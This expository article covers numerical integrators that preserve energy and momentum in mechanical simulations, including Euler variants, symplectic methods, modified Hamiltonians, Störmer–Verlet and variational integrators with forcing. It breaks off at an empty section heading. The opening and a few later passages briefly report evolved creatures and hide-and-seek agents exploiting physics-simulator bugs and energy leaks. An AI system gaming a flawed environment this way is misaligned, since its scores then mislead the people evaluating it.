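# Structure-preserving integrators: simulating motion without creating energy or momentum

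## How a simulated step can create energy

A structure-preserving integrator advances a simulated mechanical system through time while preserving some property of the exact motion, such as its energy or momentum. Simulators of robots, planets and molecules compute motion in short steps, and the rule for computing each step can itself add energy that no force in the simulated world supplied. Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher who bred virtual swimmers and walkers by simulated evolution, warned in 1994 that such creatures would inevitably find and use any energy leak in the physics, even one caused by round-off. He gave this warning even though his own simulator used a fourth-order method that estimated its error and adjusted its step. His page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* mentions outtakes in which the creatures cheated in unexpected ways. Newer search methods also find exploits, which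 are behaviours that score well only because the simulator departs from the physics its builders meant to model. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes hide-and-seek agents that repeatedly exploited bugs in their physics simulator.

### State, force and energy

The state of a mechanical system is its positions and velocities at one instant. Forces determine how the velocities change, through Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration), and the velocities determine how the positions change. Only a few simple systems have a known formula for the state at a later time, so a program starts from a known state and repeatedly applies an integrator, a rule that computes the next state from the current one. Each application advances the simulated time by the step size, h. A smaller h usually brings the computed motion closer to the exact motion but requires more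 computation.

A body of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². Potential energy is the energy stored in an arrangement of bodies, such as a stretched spring or a raised weight. Their sum, written as a function of positions and momenta, is the Hamiltonian, H. Linear momentum is mass times velocity, p = mv. Angular momentum, r × p for a body at position r relative to a chosen point, measures its motion around that point. If bodies act only on one another, without motors or friction, their exact motion keeps H, total linear momentum and total angular momentum constant.

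### Three Euler rules for a mass on a spring

The simplest test case is a unit mass on a spring. Let q be its distance from the rest position. The spring pulls back with force −w²q, where w is the angular frequency, so that one full oscillation takes 2π/w seconds. The energy is

E = ½v² + ½w²q²

and in the exact motion it never changes, because the spring takes from one term exactly what it gives to the other.

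Explicit Euler, which dates from the mid-eighteenth century, computes both updates from the old state:

qₙ₊₁ = qₙ + h vₙ  
vₙ₊₁ = vₙ − h w² qₙ

Implicit Euler uses the new state on the right-hand side instead:

qₙ₊₁ = qₙ + h vₙ₊₁  
vₙ₊₁ = vₙ − h w² qₙ₊₁

The unknowns now stand on both sides, so the program has to solve an equation at every step. Semi-implicit Euler updates the velocity first and then moves the position with the new velocity:

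vₙ₊₁ = vₙ − h w² qₙ  
qₙ₊₁ = qₙ + h vₙ₊₁

This rule takes no more computation than explicit Euler. The two differ in code only in which velocity the position update uses. *A Geometric Approach to Structure-Preserving Integrators for Mechanical Systems* (Vivek, Martin de Diego and Banavar, 2026) lists the rule as "symplectic Euler A", next to a mirror-image version that updates the position first.

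To see what explicit Euler does to the energy, put its new position and velocity into the formula for E:

Eₙ₊₁ = ½(vₙ − h w² qₙ)² + ½w²(qₙ + h vₙ)²

Expanding the squares gives one cross term −h w² qₙvₙ and one cross term +h w² qₙvₙ, which cancel. What remains is

Eₙ₊₁ = (1 + h²w²) Eₙ

Geometry gives the same result. With wq on one axis and v on the other, the exact motion follows a circle whose squared radius is 2E. Explicit Euler instead moves the point along the tangent, for a distance of hw times the radius. This takes the point outside the circle, and by Pythagoras the squared radius grows by a factor of 1 + h²w². The energy therefore grows by the same factor at every step, from every starting point.

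With w = 10 and h = 0.01, each oscillation takes about 63 steps, which does not look coarse. But each step multiplies the energy by 1.01. After one simulated second, or 100 steps, the energy is 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times its initial value, and after ten seconds it is about 21,000 times its initial value. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025) set the case w = 1 as an exercise in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* and point out that the growth is exponential.

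Smaller steps slow the energy growth but don't stop it. Over a time t, the energy is multiplied by a factor close to exp(h w² t), so for w = 10, cutting h to 0.001 still leaves a gain of about 10.5 percent per second. Frequency affects the growth more than step size does because it is squared in the exponent. A stiff spring with w = 1000, simulated at a thousand steps per second, has hw = 1, and explicit Euler doubles its energy at every step.

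For implicit Euler the calculation is already done. Solve its two equations for the old state and they become qₙ = qₙ₊₁ − h vₙ₊₁ and vₙ = vₙ₊₁ + h w² qₙ₊₁, which is explicit Euler run backwards from the new state with step −h. The sign of h disappears in the square, so Eₙ = (1 + h²w²) Eₙ₊₁, or

Eₙ₊₁ = Eₙ / (1 + h²w²)

With the same numbers, the spring keeps only 37 percent of its energy after one second, although the model has no friction or drag. An optimizer cannot gain energy from this error, but it will evaluate designs as if friction were present.

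Implicit Euler does not prevent energy gain for every force. A short calculation shows that it never raises the energy when the graph of the potential energy curves upward everywhere, as a spring's does, but the calculation does not apply to gravity. In *Dynamics, numerical analysis, and some geometry*, Gauckler, Hairer and Lubich (2017) used the Euler rules to simulate the sun and the outer planets over 200,000 days. Under explicit Euler, the planets spiralled outwards. Under implicit Euler, they spiralled into the sun and were finally thrown out of the system. Semi-implicit Euler and its mirror image gave qualitatively correct orbits with a small energy error, even with a much larger step.

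Semi-implicit Euler behaves the same way on the spring. If the mass starts from rest with w = 10 and h = 0.01, the computed energy falls by 1 percent in the first step, then moves between roughly 5 percent below and 5 percent above its starting value, however long the run. The true energy stays within this range because the method keeps a slightly altered version of it constant.

Momentum is partly an easier matter. When bodies push on each other with equal and opposite forces, the changes in their momenta cancel, and all three Euler rules keep the total linear momentum. Angular momentum separates them. For a unit mass at position r, pulled towards a fixed centre by a force F, one step of explicit Euler gives

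(r + hv) × (v + hF) = r × v + h² v × F

The extra term always has the same direction as the existing angular momentum, so an attracted body gains rotation without a physical cause. Semi-implicit Euler produces no such term. *Splitting and composition methods in the numerical integration of differential equations* (2008) compares the two rules on two bodies in orbit. The explicit Euler orbit spirals outwards, while the semi-implicit orbit keeps its angular momentum exactly and turns slowly in its plane.

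### What symplectic means

Gauckler and colleagues' well-behaved rules all preserve a kind of area. In a plane with position on one axis and momentum on the other, a small patch of starting states represents many copies of the simulation that begin slightly differently. Exact frictionless motion moves, turns and stretches this patch but leaves its area unchanged. An integrator is symplectic if its steps also preserve the area. With several positions and momenta, the steps must preserve the sum of the signed areas of the patch's projections onto the separate position-momentum planes. Gauckler and colleagues write this condition as MᵀJM = J, where M is the derivative matrix of one step and J is a fixed matrix that pairs each position with its momentum. For a single position and momentum, the condition is that M has determinant 1.

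For the spring with w = 10 and h = 0.01, we can calculate by hand how one step changes the area of the unit square with corners (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), where the first coordinate is position and the second is momentum. Explicit Euler leaves (0,0) in place, sends (1,0) to (1,−1) and sends (0,1) to (0.01,1). The square becomes a parallelogram of area 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.01 = 1.01. Semi-implicit Euler sends (1,0) to (0.99,−1) and (0,1) to (0.01,1), so the area stays at 0.99 + 0.01 = 1. Vivek and colleagues give the general determinants, which are the factors by which a step multiplies area, for mass m and stiffness k: 1 + h²k/m for explicit Euler, the reciprocal of that for implicit Euler, and 1 for the symplectic rules. Since k/m is w², the first two are also the factors by which explicit and implicit Euler multiply the energy at each step.

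| Rule | Area of a unit square after one step | Energy of the spring after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1.01 | 2.7 times the start |
| Implicit Euler | 0.99 | 0.37 times the start |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 1 | within about 5 percent of the start, if released from rest |

A rule that preserves area cannot push every state outwards at once, as explicit Euler does. Energy can still grow, though, because a patch of states can keep its area while becoming ever longer and thinner. This happens to the spring when hw exceeds 2. Ehrhardt and colleagues give the safe range as 0 < h < 2 for w = 1, which for w = 10 means a step below 0.2 seconds. Past that limit, semi-implicit Euler is still symplectic, but the spring's computed energy grows without bound.

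### Three promises about energy

The statement that an integrator "conserves energy" can mean any of three things, and the differences matter a good deal once an optimizer is searching for errors.

A method conserves H exactly if the computed value is the same after every step, apart from rounding and equation-solver error. None of the Euler rules does this.

A bounded energy error is a weaker guarantee than exact conservation. The computed energy may be wrong at any given moment, but the error stays within a fixed band that narrows as h shrinks. Semi-implicit Euler has this property on the spring, and so does Störmer–Verlet, or leapfrog, the standard second-order symplectic method. *Time-symmetry, symplecticity and stability of Euler-Maclaurin and Lanczos-Dyche integration* (2019) shows the difference between bounded error and exact conservation by plotting Verlet paths with a deliberately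 large step of 0.75. The paths close up on themselves, as symplectic paths should here, but they are not the circles that constant energy would require.

Both promises concern a system left to itself. A robot has motors that add energy and joints that turn energy into heat, so a simulator that held the robot's energy constant would be wrong. The designer can instead promise a power balance, meaning that stored energy changes by exactly what the motors supply minus what friction removes. If the motors supply 5 joules during a step and friction removes 2, the stored energy must rise by 3. If it rises by 3.1, the integrator has created 0.1 joules. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) therefore uses the power balance instead of conservation for damped systems with motors.

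A related but looser requirement is that the simulated system be passive, meaning that it never gives out more energy than it initially stored plus what it has received since. Implicit Euler applied to the spring is passive, but it violates the energy balance because the spring loses energy even though the model has no friction.

A bound on the energy error is the easiest guarantee to overinterpret. An error band of 5 percent is harmless on an undisturbed spring because the energy always returns to its earlier value. But a controller disturbs the system and can choose when to act, so a bound proved for undisturbed motion doesn't show whether the controller could extract energy each time the computed value is too high.

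### Integration error and model error

All the errors so far come from the stepping rule. Explicit Euler produced energy even though the equations for the spring were exactly right. A simulator can also be wrong because its equations, or the numbers in them, do not match the machine. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of why robots trained in simulation fail in the real world, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) list modelling, parameter values and numerical integrators as separate sources of error. Their examples of modelling errors include treating links that bend as rigid and using contact formulas too simple for real surfaces. Parameter errors include a wrong mass or friction value. They warn that a control policy may learn to exploit inaccurate dynamics, whatever the source.

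Shrinking the step h is a practical way to distinguish integration error from model error, because only integration error goes away as h goes to zero. If the model has a wrong mass, even a perfect integrator would conserve the energy computed with that wrong mass.

Integration error can violate energy conservation more than errors in the model's physical parameters do. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured it on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that learning programs practise swinging upright, in the widely used Gymnasium collection of test problems. By default, Acrobot uses a step of 0.2 seconds and a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, a general-purpose rule that is accurate for small steps but not symplectic. At that step the relative energy drift was 3.55 × 10⁻³, larger than the violation produced by even a 30 percent error in a link's mass or length. At a step of 0.05 seconds the drift fell to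 4.19 × 10⁻⁶, and their test could then detect parameter errors of 0.1 percent. A 30 percent error in mass would certainly show in other ways, but when energy is the only measure, error from the stepping rule can hide a substantial fault in the model.

We can prove how an integrator affects energy and momentum under certain assumptions, but we need tests with contacts, joints and changing step sizes to see what happens when those assumptions fail. Long use in astronomy and chemistry is evidence about reliability over very many steps. We can learn how often an optimizer encounters and exploits errors in energy or momentum only from measurements of robot simulators and reports of actual exploits.

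## Symplectic methods: what is proved about their energy error

Backward error analysis is the standard way to find the altered energy that semi-implicit Euler keeps constant. It constructs a different equation of motion whose exact solution passes through the computed points, or very near them. Ordinary error analysis instead measures how far those points lie from the exact motion of the original system. For a symplectic method, the new equation describes another frictionless system close to the original, and the energy this system conserves is the modified Hamiltonian.

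### Constructing the modified equation

Write the whole state as y and the exact equation of motion as ẏ = F(y), where the dot stands for a rate of change. Hairer, Lubich and Wanner (2003), in *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method*, start from a trial equation with unknown corrections:

ẏ = F(y) + h F₂(y) + h² F₃(y) + …

They follow this equation exactly for a time h and expand the result in powers of h. They expand one step of the integrator in the same way and require the two expansions to agree power by power. The h² terms agree only if

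F₂ = D₂ − ½F′F

Here D₂ is the coefficient of h² in the integrator's step, and F′F is the rate at which F changes along the exact motion. The h³ terms then determine F₃, and so on.

For a unit mass on a spring of stiffness k = w², momentum equals velocity, and the exact equations are q̇ = p and ṗ = −kq. An explicit Euler step contains no h² term, so D₂ is zero and the first correction gives

q̇ = p + ½hk q  
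ṗ = −kq + ½hk p

Both extra terms push the state outwards, like friction with the wrong sign. Under these equations the energy grows in proportion to exp(hkt), which is the growth found earlier for small steps. Semi-implicit Euler moves the position with the new momentum, and this puts a term −h²kq into its step. The first correction becomes

q̇ = p − ½hk q  
ṗ = −kq + ½hk p

Only one sign has changed, but these equations now have a conserved energy. Any Hamiltonian H generates motion through q̇ = ∂H/∂p and ṗ = −∂H/∂q, and the pair above comes from

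H̃ = ½p² + ½kq² − ½hk pq

No such function generates explicit Euler's pair, because Hamiltonian motion preserves area and those equations enlarge it.

The construction also works when the force is not proportional to distance. For a unit mass with any smooth potential energy U(q), Hairer, in *Challenges in Geometric Numerical Integration*, gives the modified Hamiltonian of semi-implicit Euler as

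H̃ = ½p² + U − (h/2)U′p + (h²/12)(U′² + U″p²) + …

He tried it on a potential with two valleys, U = ½(q² − 1)², using a coarse step of 0.3. The computed points stayed on what looked like a closed curve, and the exact solution of the shortened modified equation followed them closely. Under explicit Euler, the motion spiralled away from the bottom of each valley.

### The spring's exact invariant

Twice the first-order H̃ of the spring is p² + kq² − hk·pq. Semi-implicit Euler conserves this expression exactly, and a few lines of algebra confirm it. Call the new momentum P = p − hkq and the new position Q = q + hP. In

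P² + kQ² − hk PQ

replace Q by q + hP. The two terms in h²kP² cancel, which leaves P² + hk qP + kq², or P(P + hkq) + kq². By the first line of the rule, P + hkq is the old momentum p. The expression is therefore Pp + kq², and putting in P = p − hkq gives p² + kq² − hk·pq, the value before the step.

The width of the energy band follows from this invariant. Since p² + kq² is twice the true energy E, and the size of w·pq can never exceed E, the term hk·pq lies between −hwE and +hwE. A mass released from rest at energy E₀ has an invariant of 2E₀, so at every later step

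2E₀/(2 + hw) ≤ E ≤ 2E₀/(2 − hw)

With hw = 0.1 the limits are 0.952E₀ and 1.053E₀, about 5 percent either way. Halving the step roughly halves the band.

At hw = 2 the upper limit divides by zero. The invariant is then (p − wq)², which can stay constant while p and wq both grow. If the mass is released with wq = 1 and p = 0, the first three steps raise p² + w²q² from 1 to 13, 41 and 85, while (p − wq)² stays at 1. Conserving a modified energy exactly therefore limits the true energy only if the modified energy is large whenever p or q is large.

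### Störmer–Verlet and splitting

Störmer–Verlet updates the momentum in two halves, with the move in between. For a unit mass under a force f(q), the rule is

P = pₙ + ½h f(qₙ)  
qₙ₊₁ = qₙ + h P  
pₙ₊₁ = P + ½h f(qₙ₊₁)

Each step needs only one new force calculation, because it reuses the force calculated at the end of the previous step. Carl Störmer used higher-order variants in 1907 to compute the paths of charged particles in the Earth's magnetic field, and Loup Verlet applied the rule to molecules in 1967. Hairer and colleagues trace it back to Newton's *Principia*.

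For the spring, f = −kq. The first and last lines of the rule give the difference and the sum of the two momenta:

pₙ₊₁ − pₙ = −½hk(qₙ + qₙ₊₁)  
pₙ₊₁ + pₙ = 2P(1 − h²k/4)

Their product is the change in p² over the step. The change in q² is hP(qₙ + qₙ₊₁), so p² changes by exactly −k(1 − h²k/4) times as much as q² does. Störmer–Verlet therefore conserves

p² + k(1 − h²k/4) q²

With hw = 0.1, h²k/4 is 0.0025, so a mass released from rest loses at most 0.25 percent of its energy and then regains it. The energy varies over a range about forty times narrower than with semi-implicit Euler. Halving the step divides the error by four. At hw = 2 the coefficient of q² is zero, and the invariant no longer limits the position.

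The two methods are closely related, despite their different energy errors. When Hairer and colleagues merge the last line of each Störmer–Verlet step with the first line of the next, they get semi-implicit Euler's formula, except that each momentum now belongs to a time halfway between two positions. Most of Euler's 5 percent energy error therefore comes from computing the energy with a position and a momentum half a step apart in time.

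Splitting is a general way to produce methods of this kind. Suppose H is the sum of a kinetic part T(p), which depends only on momentum, and a potential part U(q), which depends only on position. Under U alone, the positions stay fixed and the momenta change at a constant rate (a kick). Under T alone, the momenta stay constant and the bodies move in straight lines (a drift). A program can compute both motions exactly. Each preserves area because it is the exact motion of a Hamiltonian system, so any sequence of them also preserves area. A kick followed by a drift is semi-implicit Euler, and half a kick, a drift and another half kick make Störmer–Verlet. The second sequence is the same in reverse order, so its modified equation has no odd powers of h and the first correction is of order h².

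These methods are explicit, meaning that no step needs an equation solver, only when the kinetic energy does not depend on position. In a robot arm described by its joint angles, it does: folding the elbow brings the forearm closer to the shoulder and reduces the inertia that the shoulder motor has to turn. The first half kick then becomes

P = pₙ − ½h ∂H/∂q (P, qₙ)

with the unknown P on both sides. René De Vogelaere worked out this implicit version in 1956, in a paper that never reached a journal. Modin and Söderlind (2011), in *Geometric Integration of Hamiltonian Systems Perturbed by Rayleigh Damping*, keep their splitting schemes free of such equations by assuming coordinates in which a program can compute the kinetic motion explicitly. For systems of particles, ordinary Cartesian coordinates usually serve, because the inertia is then constant.

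### The general theorem

For the spring, the later terms of the series only multiply the invariant by a constant. Other systems lack this shortcut, so the proof must show that every correction comes from an energy function and that the infinite series can be used.

The first point follows from symplecticity by induction on the corrections. Suppose that all corrections found so far come from a Hamiltonian. Then the exact motion with those corrections included is symplectic, and so is the integrator. The leading difference between the two must therefore satisfy the symplectic condition, which implies that the next correction also comes from a Hamiltonian.

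The infinite series is harder to deal with because it usually diverges. Hairer and colleagues show how in a simple case, where Störmer–Verlet integrates a force that depends only on time and becomes infinite at a distance R in the complex plane. The terms shrink until their order reaches about 2πR/h and then grow without limit. The best place to cut the series is at its smallest term, which is roughly e^(−2πR/h). Halving the step therefore roughly squares what is left over, which for R = 1 falls from about 3 × 10⁻⁶ at h = 0.5 to about 10⁻¹¹ at h = 0.25.

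Benettin and Giorgilli (1994), in *On the Hamiltonian Interpolation of Near to the Identity Symplectic Mappings*, used this idea to prove that a symplectic integrator follows the motion of a nearby Hamiltonian to within the computer's rounding error. Hairer and Lubich (1997), in *The life-span of backward error analysis for numerical integrators*, derived bounds directly from the original equation of motion, and Reich (1999), in *Backward Error Analysis for Numerical Integrators*, simplified the proof. Take a symplectic method of order r, where r is 1 for semi-implicit Euler and 2 for Störmer–Verlet, and let H̃ be the modified Hamiltonian cut at the best point. In Hairer and Lubich's form, the theorem gives

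|H̃(pₙ, qₙ) − H̃(p₀, q₀)| ≤ C e^(−c/h)  
|H(pₙ, qₙ) − H(p₀, q₀)| ≤ C hʳ

for up to e^(c/h) steps, with positive constants C and c that do not depend on h or on the number of steps.

The proof adds up the small changes in H̃ over all the steps. Exact motion under H̃ conserves H̃, and each computed step ends within an exponentially small distance of that motion, so H̃ can change only by an exponentially small amount per step. In the worst case, these changes all have the same sign and their total grows in proportion to the number of steps, but it is still exponentially small after e^(c/h) steps. The true energy H differs from H̃ by an amount of size hʳ, which accounts for nearly all of the visible error. The computed energy therefore stays within a band of width hʳ for an exponentially long time.

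A high order alone does not keep the energy error within such a band. Hairer and colleagues simulated a planet on an elongated orbit with Störmer–Verlet and with Runge's method, which is also second-order but not symplectic. The two methods gave identical results for the first step. Over longer runs, Runge's method deteriorated badly, while Störmer–Verlet had small energy errors and no drift.

### What the proof assumes

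The exponential bound depends on every one of these conditions:

- The energy function is analytic, which means that near every point a power series reproduces it. For energies that are smooth but not analytic, Hairer and colleagues prove a weaker bound for Störmer–Verlet, with a possible drift of size hᴺ per unit of time, where a larger N requires more derivatives. A contact force that switches on at the moment of touching has a kink, and the construction stops there.
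- The step size never changes. H̃ contains h, so a new step size brings a new conserved function.
- The step is short compared with the fastest oscillation in the system. The constant c shrinks as the highest frequency rises.
- The computed motion stays in a bounded region where H remains analytic. If the potential rises in every direction, near-conservation of energy is enough to keep it there. Point masses under gravity can approach each other so closely that the force has no limit.
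- No motor, friction or controller acts on the system.
- The arithmetic is exact, and implicit methods solve their equations exactly.

The theorem explains why symplectic methods behave well, but its proven constants are of little use for choosing a step size in advance. Reich gives explicit constants and admits that they are rather pessimistic. His bound contains the exponential factor e^(−γ/h), and for a spring with w = 10 his formula makes γ at most about 0.00012 seconds. The factor is therefore small only for steps well below a tenth of a millisecond, yet the algebra above shows that the spring's energy stays bounded for every step below 0.2 seconds.

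### Positions and large steps

A simulation can have a bounded energy error and still get positions completely wrong. Störmer–Verlet makes the spring oscillate at an altered frequency w̃, which Hairer gives by the equation sin(hw̃/2) = hw/2. At hw = 0.1, the computed spring runs about 0.04 percent fast. With w = 10, it is half a cycle ahead after about twelve and a half minutes, so the mass is at one end of its swing when it should be at the other, even though its energy is still within 0.25 percent of the correct value.

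Hairer and colleagues prove that, for regular motions such as undisturbed orbits, the position error of Störmer–Verlet grows in proportion to time, whereas that of general methods grows with the square of time. For chaotic motion, where neighbouring paths separate exponentially, Hairer and Lubich prove that the computed points stay close to the modified motion only for a time proportional to 1/h, although the energy bound lasts exponentially long.

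Large steps fall outside the theorem altogether, and experiments with them have gone both ways. Hairer ran Störmer–Verlet on a chain of alternating soft and stiff springs, in which the stiff springs had frequency ω = 50. Even at hω = 1.95, just under the limit of 2, the energy error was very large but showed no drift up to time 20,000. A separate theory explains this result. It treats the fast oscillations as nearly those of ideal springs, and it requires the stiff frequency to be constant and the step to avoid certain resonances. In that theory, the main energy error is the kinetic energy of the stiff springs multiplied by

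γ = (hω/2)² / (1 − (hω/2)²)

This factor is about 19 at hω = 1.95 and one third at hω = 1.

Hairer's other test had no constant frequencies. He placed 100 particles in a plane, with forces that repel at short range and attract at longer range, as between simple atoms. The fastest oscillations had frequencies slightly below 25, so the rule hω < 2 would allow steps up to about 0.08. At a step of 0.06, however, the energy error grew and soon ran off the scale, so the spring's stability limit is not a safe guide for a nonlinear system. At 0.04 and below, the energy was well preserved, but neither theory applied and Hairer had no explanation for the result. At steps of this size, a trial run can show whether the energy stays bounded, but only for the motions and length of time it covers.

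## Variational integrators: momentum, forcing and optimal control

A symplectic method can keep its energy error small without conserving angular momentum. Variational integrators are symplectic methods whose derivation shows which momenta they conserve exactly. They approximate the principle from which the equations of motion follow, rather than the equations themselves. Marsden and West (2001) reviewed the theory in *Discrete mechanics and variational integrators* and used it to treat Störmer–Verlet and many other symplectic methods in a single framework.

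### From stationary action to a stepping rule

Suppose a ball leaves one point at a known time and reaches another at a later known time. Many imaginable paths fit this schedule. For each path, we subtract the potential energy U from the kinetic energy T at every instant and add up the result over the trip. The difference T − U is the Lagrangian, and the total is the action. On the real path the action is stationary, which means that a small change to the path, with both ends held fixed, leaves the action unchanged to first order. Similarly, a small step at the bottom of a valley barely changes a walker's height. Requiring the action to be stationary for every possible small change gives Newton's second law.

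A program stores only a list of positions q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on, separated by the step size h. It therefore needs a discrete Lagrangian Λ(qₙ, qₙ₊₁), a formula that approximates the action over a single step. For a unit mass, the trapezoid choice takes the average velocity over the step and the mean of the two potential energies:

Λ(qₙ, qₙ₊₁) = (qₙ₊₁ − qₙ)²/(2h) − (h/2)[U(qₙ) + U(qₙ₊₁)]

The action of the whole list is the sum of Λ over the steps. Each position between the two ends appears in only two terms of the sum, one for the step that arrives there and one for the step that leaves. Write Λ₁ and Λ₂ for the derivatives of Λ with respect to its first and second position. The sum is then stationary if, at every such position,

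Λ₂(qₙ₋₁, qₙ) + Λ₁(qₙ, qₙ₊₁) = 0

These are the discrete Euler–Lagrange equations. Given two successive positions, the program solves them for the next one. For the trapezoid choice, the two derivatives are

Λ₂(qₙ₋₁, qₙ) = (qₙ − qₙ₋₁)/h − (h/2)U′(qₙ)  
Λ₁(qₙ, qₙ₊₁) = −(qₙ₊₁ − qₙ)/h − (h/2)U′(qₙ)

and setting their sum to zero gives

qₙ₊₁ − 2qₙ + qₙ₋₁ = −h² U′(qₙ)

This is Störmer–Verlet written without momenta. To recover the momenta, define

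pₙ = −Λ₁(qₙ, qₙ₊₁)  
pₙ₊₁ = Λ₂(qₙ, qₙ₊₁)

Two neighbouring steps each define a momentum at the position they share, and the discrete Euler–Lagrange equation makes the two values equal. With P = (qₙ₊₁ − qₙ)/h, the definitions become pₙ = P + (h/2)U′(qₙ) and pₙ₊₁ = P − (h/2)U′(qₙ₊₁). These three equations are equivalent to the half kick, drift and half kick of the previous section.

Other choices of Λ produce other integrators. If Λ contains hU(qₙ) instead of the mean, the recursion for the positions stays the same, but the momenta change and the result is semi-implicit Euler. If Λ contains the potential at the midpoint of the step, the result is an implicit method. If the error of Λ over one step is of size hʳ⁺¹, the integrator has order r (West, 2004, *Variational Integrators*). Some engineers used variational integrators before anyone had described them as such. The Newmark family dates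 from 1959 and is common in programs that simulate vibrating structures. Kane, Marsden and colleagues (2000) showed that it has a variational form in *Variational integrators and the Newmark algorithm for conservative and dissipative mechanical systems*.

Every variational integrator is symplectic. The proof is short for one position and one momentum. Both the old state (qₙ, pₙ) and the new state (qₙ₊₁, pₙ₊₁) are functions of the pair (qₙ, qₙ₊₁). The maps from this pair to the old state and to the new state both multiply areas by minus the mixed second derivative of Λ, so the step from the old state to the new one multiplies areas by 1. The energy bounds of the previous section therefore apply, under the conditions listed there.

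West tested how much this helps when estimating a long-run average rather than an exact path. He simulated a lattice of masses and springs up to time 100,000 and measured the average kinetic energy. A fourth-order Runge–Kutta method lost substantial energy at large steps, while a first-order variational method did not. On a version with ideal springs, for which he could calculate the exact average, the first-order method needed less computation than Runge–Kutta to get within 1 to 5 percent. Runge–Kutta needed less when he required more accuracy, but a fourth-order variational method was more efficient than both.

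### Exact momentum from symmetry

Emmy Noether's theorem connects symmetries with conserved quantities. If shifting every position by the same amount leaves the physics unchanged, total linear momentum is constant, and if a rotation leaves it unchanged, angular momentum is constant. The discrete version of the theorem has a short proof.

Let ξ(q) be the velocity with which a symmetry moves the point q. A sideways shift moves every point with the same velocity, whereas a rotation moves distant points faster. Suppose that Λ does not change when the symmetry moves both of its positions together. Its derivative along that motion is then zero:

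Λ₁(qₙ, qₙ₊₁)·ξ(qₙ) + Λ₂(qₙ, qₙ₊₁)·ξ(qₙ₊₁) = 0

By the definitions of the momenta, this is the same as

pₙ₊₁·ξ(qₙ₊₁) = pₙ·ξ(qₙ)

The quantity p·ξ(q) therefore has the same value after every step. The proof does not assume that h is small or use a modified momentum. Only rounding error and, for implicit methods, incomplete convergence of the equation solver can change the value.

Suppose two bodies have masses m₁ and m₂, positions r₁ and r₂, and a potential energy that depends only on the distance between them. The trapezoid Λ then depends only on how far each body moves during the step and on the distance between the bodies at the start and end of the step. Shifting both bodies by the same vector at both times changes none of these distances, so the total linear momentum p₁ + p₂ is conserved. Rotating everything about an axis a also leaves the distances unchanged. Here ξ(r) = a × r, and since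 p·(a × r) = a·(r × p), the conserved quantity is the total angular momentum about that axis. The integrator conserves it exactly even when the step is so large that the computed orbit is plainly wrong.

A small change to Λ can destroy this result. Hold one body at the origin, let a unit mass move around it in a plane, and evaluate the potential at the old x and the new y:

Λ = [(xₙ₊₁ − xₙ)² + (yₙ₊₁ − yₙ)²]/(2h) − h U(xₙ, yₙ₊₁)

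The resulting method is variational, symplectic and explicit. It applies semi-implicit Euler to x and the mirror-image rule to y. But the point (xₙ, yₙ₊₁) combines coordinates from two different times, and when we rotate the old and new positions together, its distance from the origin changes. Λ therefore lacks the rotational symmetry of the physics. For a spring of stiffness k that pulls towards the origin, the derivative of Λ along a rotation shows what happens to the angular momentum ℓ:

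ℓₙ₊₁ + hk xₙ₊₁yₙ₊₁ = ℓₙ + hk xₙyₙ

On a nearly circular orbit of radius 1 with k = 1 and h = 0.1, the product xy varies between about −½ and ½. The angular momentum, which should stay at 1, therefore varies by about 5 percent either way. It still returns to its starting value, because the added term depends only on the current position. With gravity, the factor that replaces k changes from step to step, so the gains and losses need not cancel over an orbit.

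Noether's theorem also explains why variational integrators do not conserve energy exactly. In exact mechanics, energy is conserved when the system is symmetric under shifts in time. The discrete proof does not extend to energy because a fixed time grid cannot be shifted by arbitrarily small amounts. Some methods recover exact conservation by also solving for the step size.

### Adding motors and damping

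The action covers only forces that come from a potential energy. Motors and friction enter through the Lagrange–d'Alembert principle, which adds the work that these forces would do during each small imagined change of the path. West credits Kane and colleagues with the discrete version. Each step has two impulses (forces multiplied by time), f⁻ₙ acting at its starting position and f⁺ₙ at its end. The equation for a position now also contains the impulses of the two steps that meet there:

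Λ₂(qₙ₋₁, qₙ) + Λ₁(qₙ, qₙ₊₁) + f⁺ₙ₋₁ + f⁻ₙ = 0

The momenta become pₙ = −Λ₁ − f⁻ₙ and pₙ₊₁ = Λ₂ + f⁺ₙ. Repeating the Noether calculation gives

pₙ₊₁·ξ(qₙ₊₁) − pₙ·ξ(qₙ) = f⁻ₙ·ξ(qₙ) + f⁺ₙ·ξ(qₙ₊₁)

The momentum now changes by exactly the impulse that the modelled forces supply in the direction of the symmetry. A motor that pushes two parts of a floating robot against each other should supply no net impulse, so the robot should be unable to set itself spinning.

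This guarantee also depends on how the program discretizes the force. Suppose two bodies pull on each other along the line that joins them. If the program calculates the pull from the old positions and applies it there, the right-hand side is zero. If it instead applies that pull at the new positions, the line between the bodies has turned, and the two forces produce a small net torque. An optimizer could use that torque to spin the robot, even though Λ is rotationally symmetric.

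The forced principle guarantees much less about energy, because the bound that holds for exponentially long times covers only motion without motors or friction. In *Discrete Mechanics and Optimal Control*, Junge, Marsden and Ober-Blöbaum (2005) write that variational integrators track the energy of forced and damped systems much better than standard methods. They expect this to make the energy budget of a controlled system more accurate, but do not prove a bound.

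The spring allows an exact answer. Let a motor push a unit mass on a spring with a force u that stays constant during the step, and give half of the impulse to each end. In the Störmer–Verlet calculation of the previous section, the difference of the two momenta gains a term hu, while their sum stays the same. Multiplying the two as before shows that

½p² + ½k(1 − h²k/4)q²

grows during each step by (1 − h²k/4) · u(qₙ₊₁ − qₙ). The second factor is the motor's work, force times distance. If a controller drives the mass through any sequence of pushes and brings it back to its starting position and momentum, the left-hand side has not changed, so the motor's total work is zero. For hw below 2, no choice of pushes can extract free energy from this simulated spring. At hw = 0.1 the altered energy rises by 0.25 percent less than the work that the motor does. The derivation uses the fact that the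 spring's force is proportional to distance, and the Lagrange–d'Alembert principle supplies no such identity for other forces.

### Discrete equations inside a trajectory optimizer

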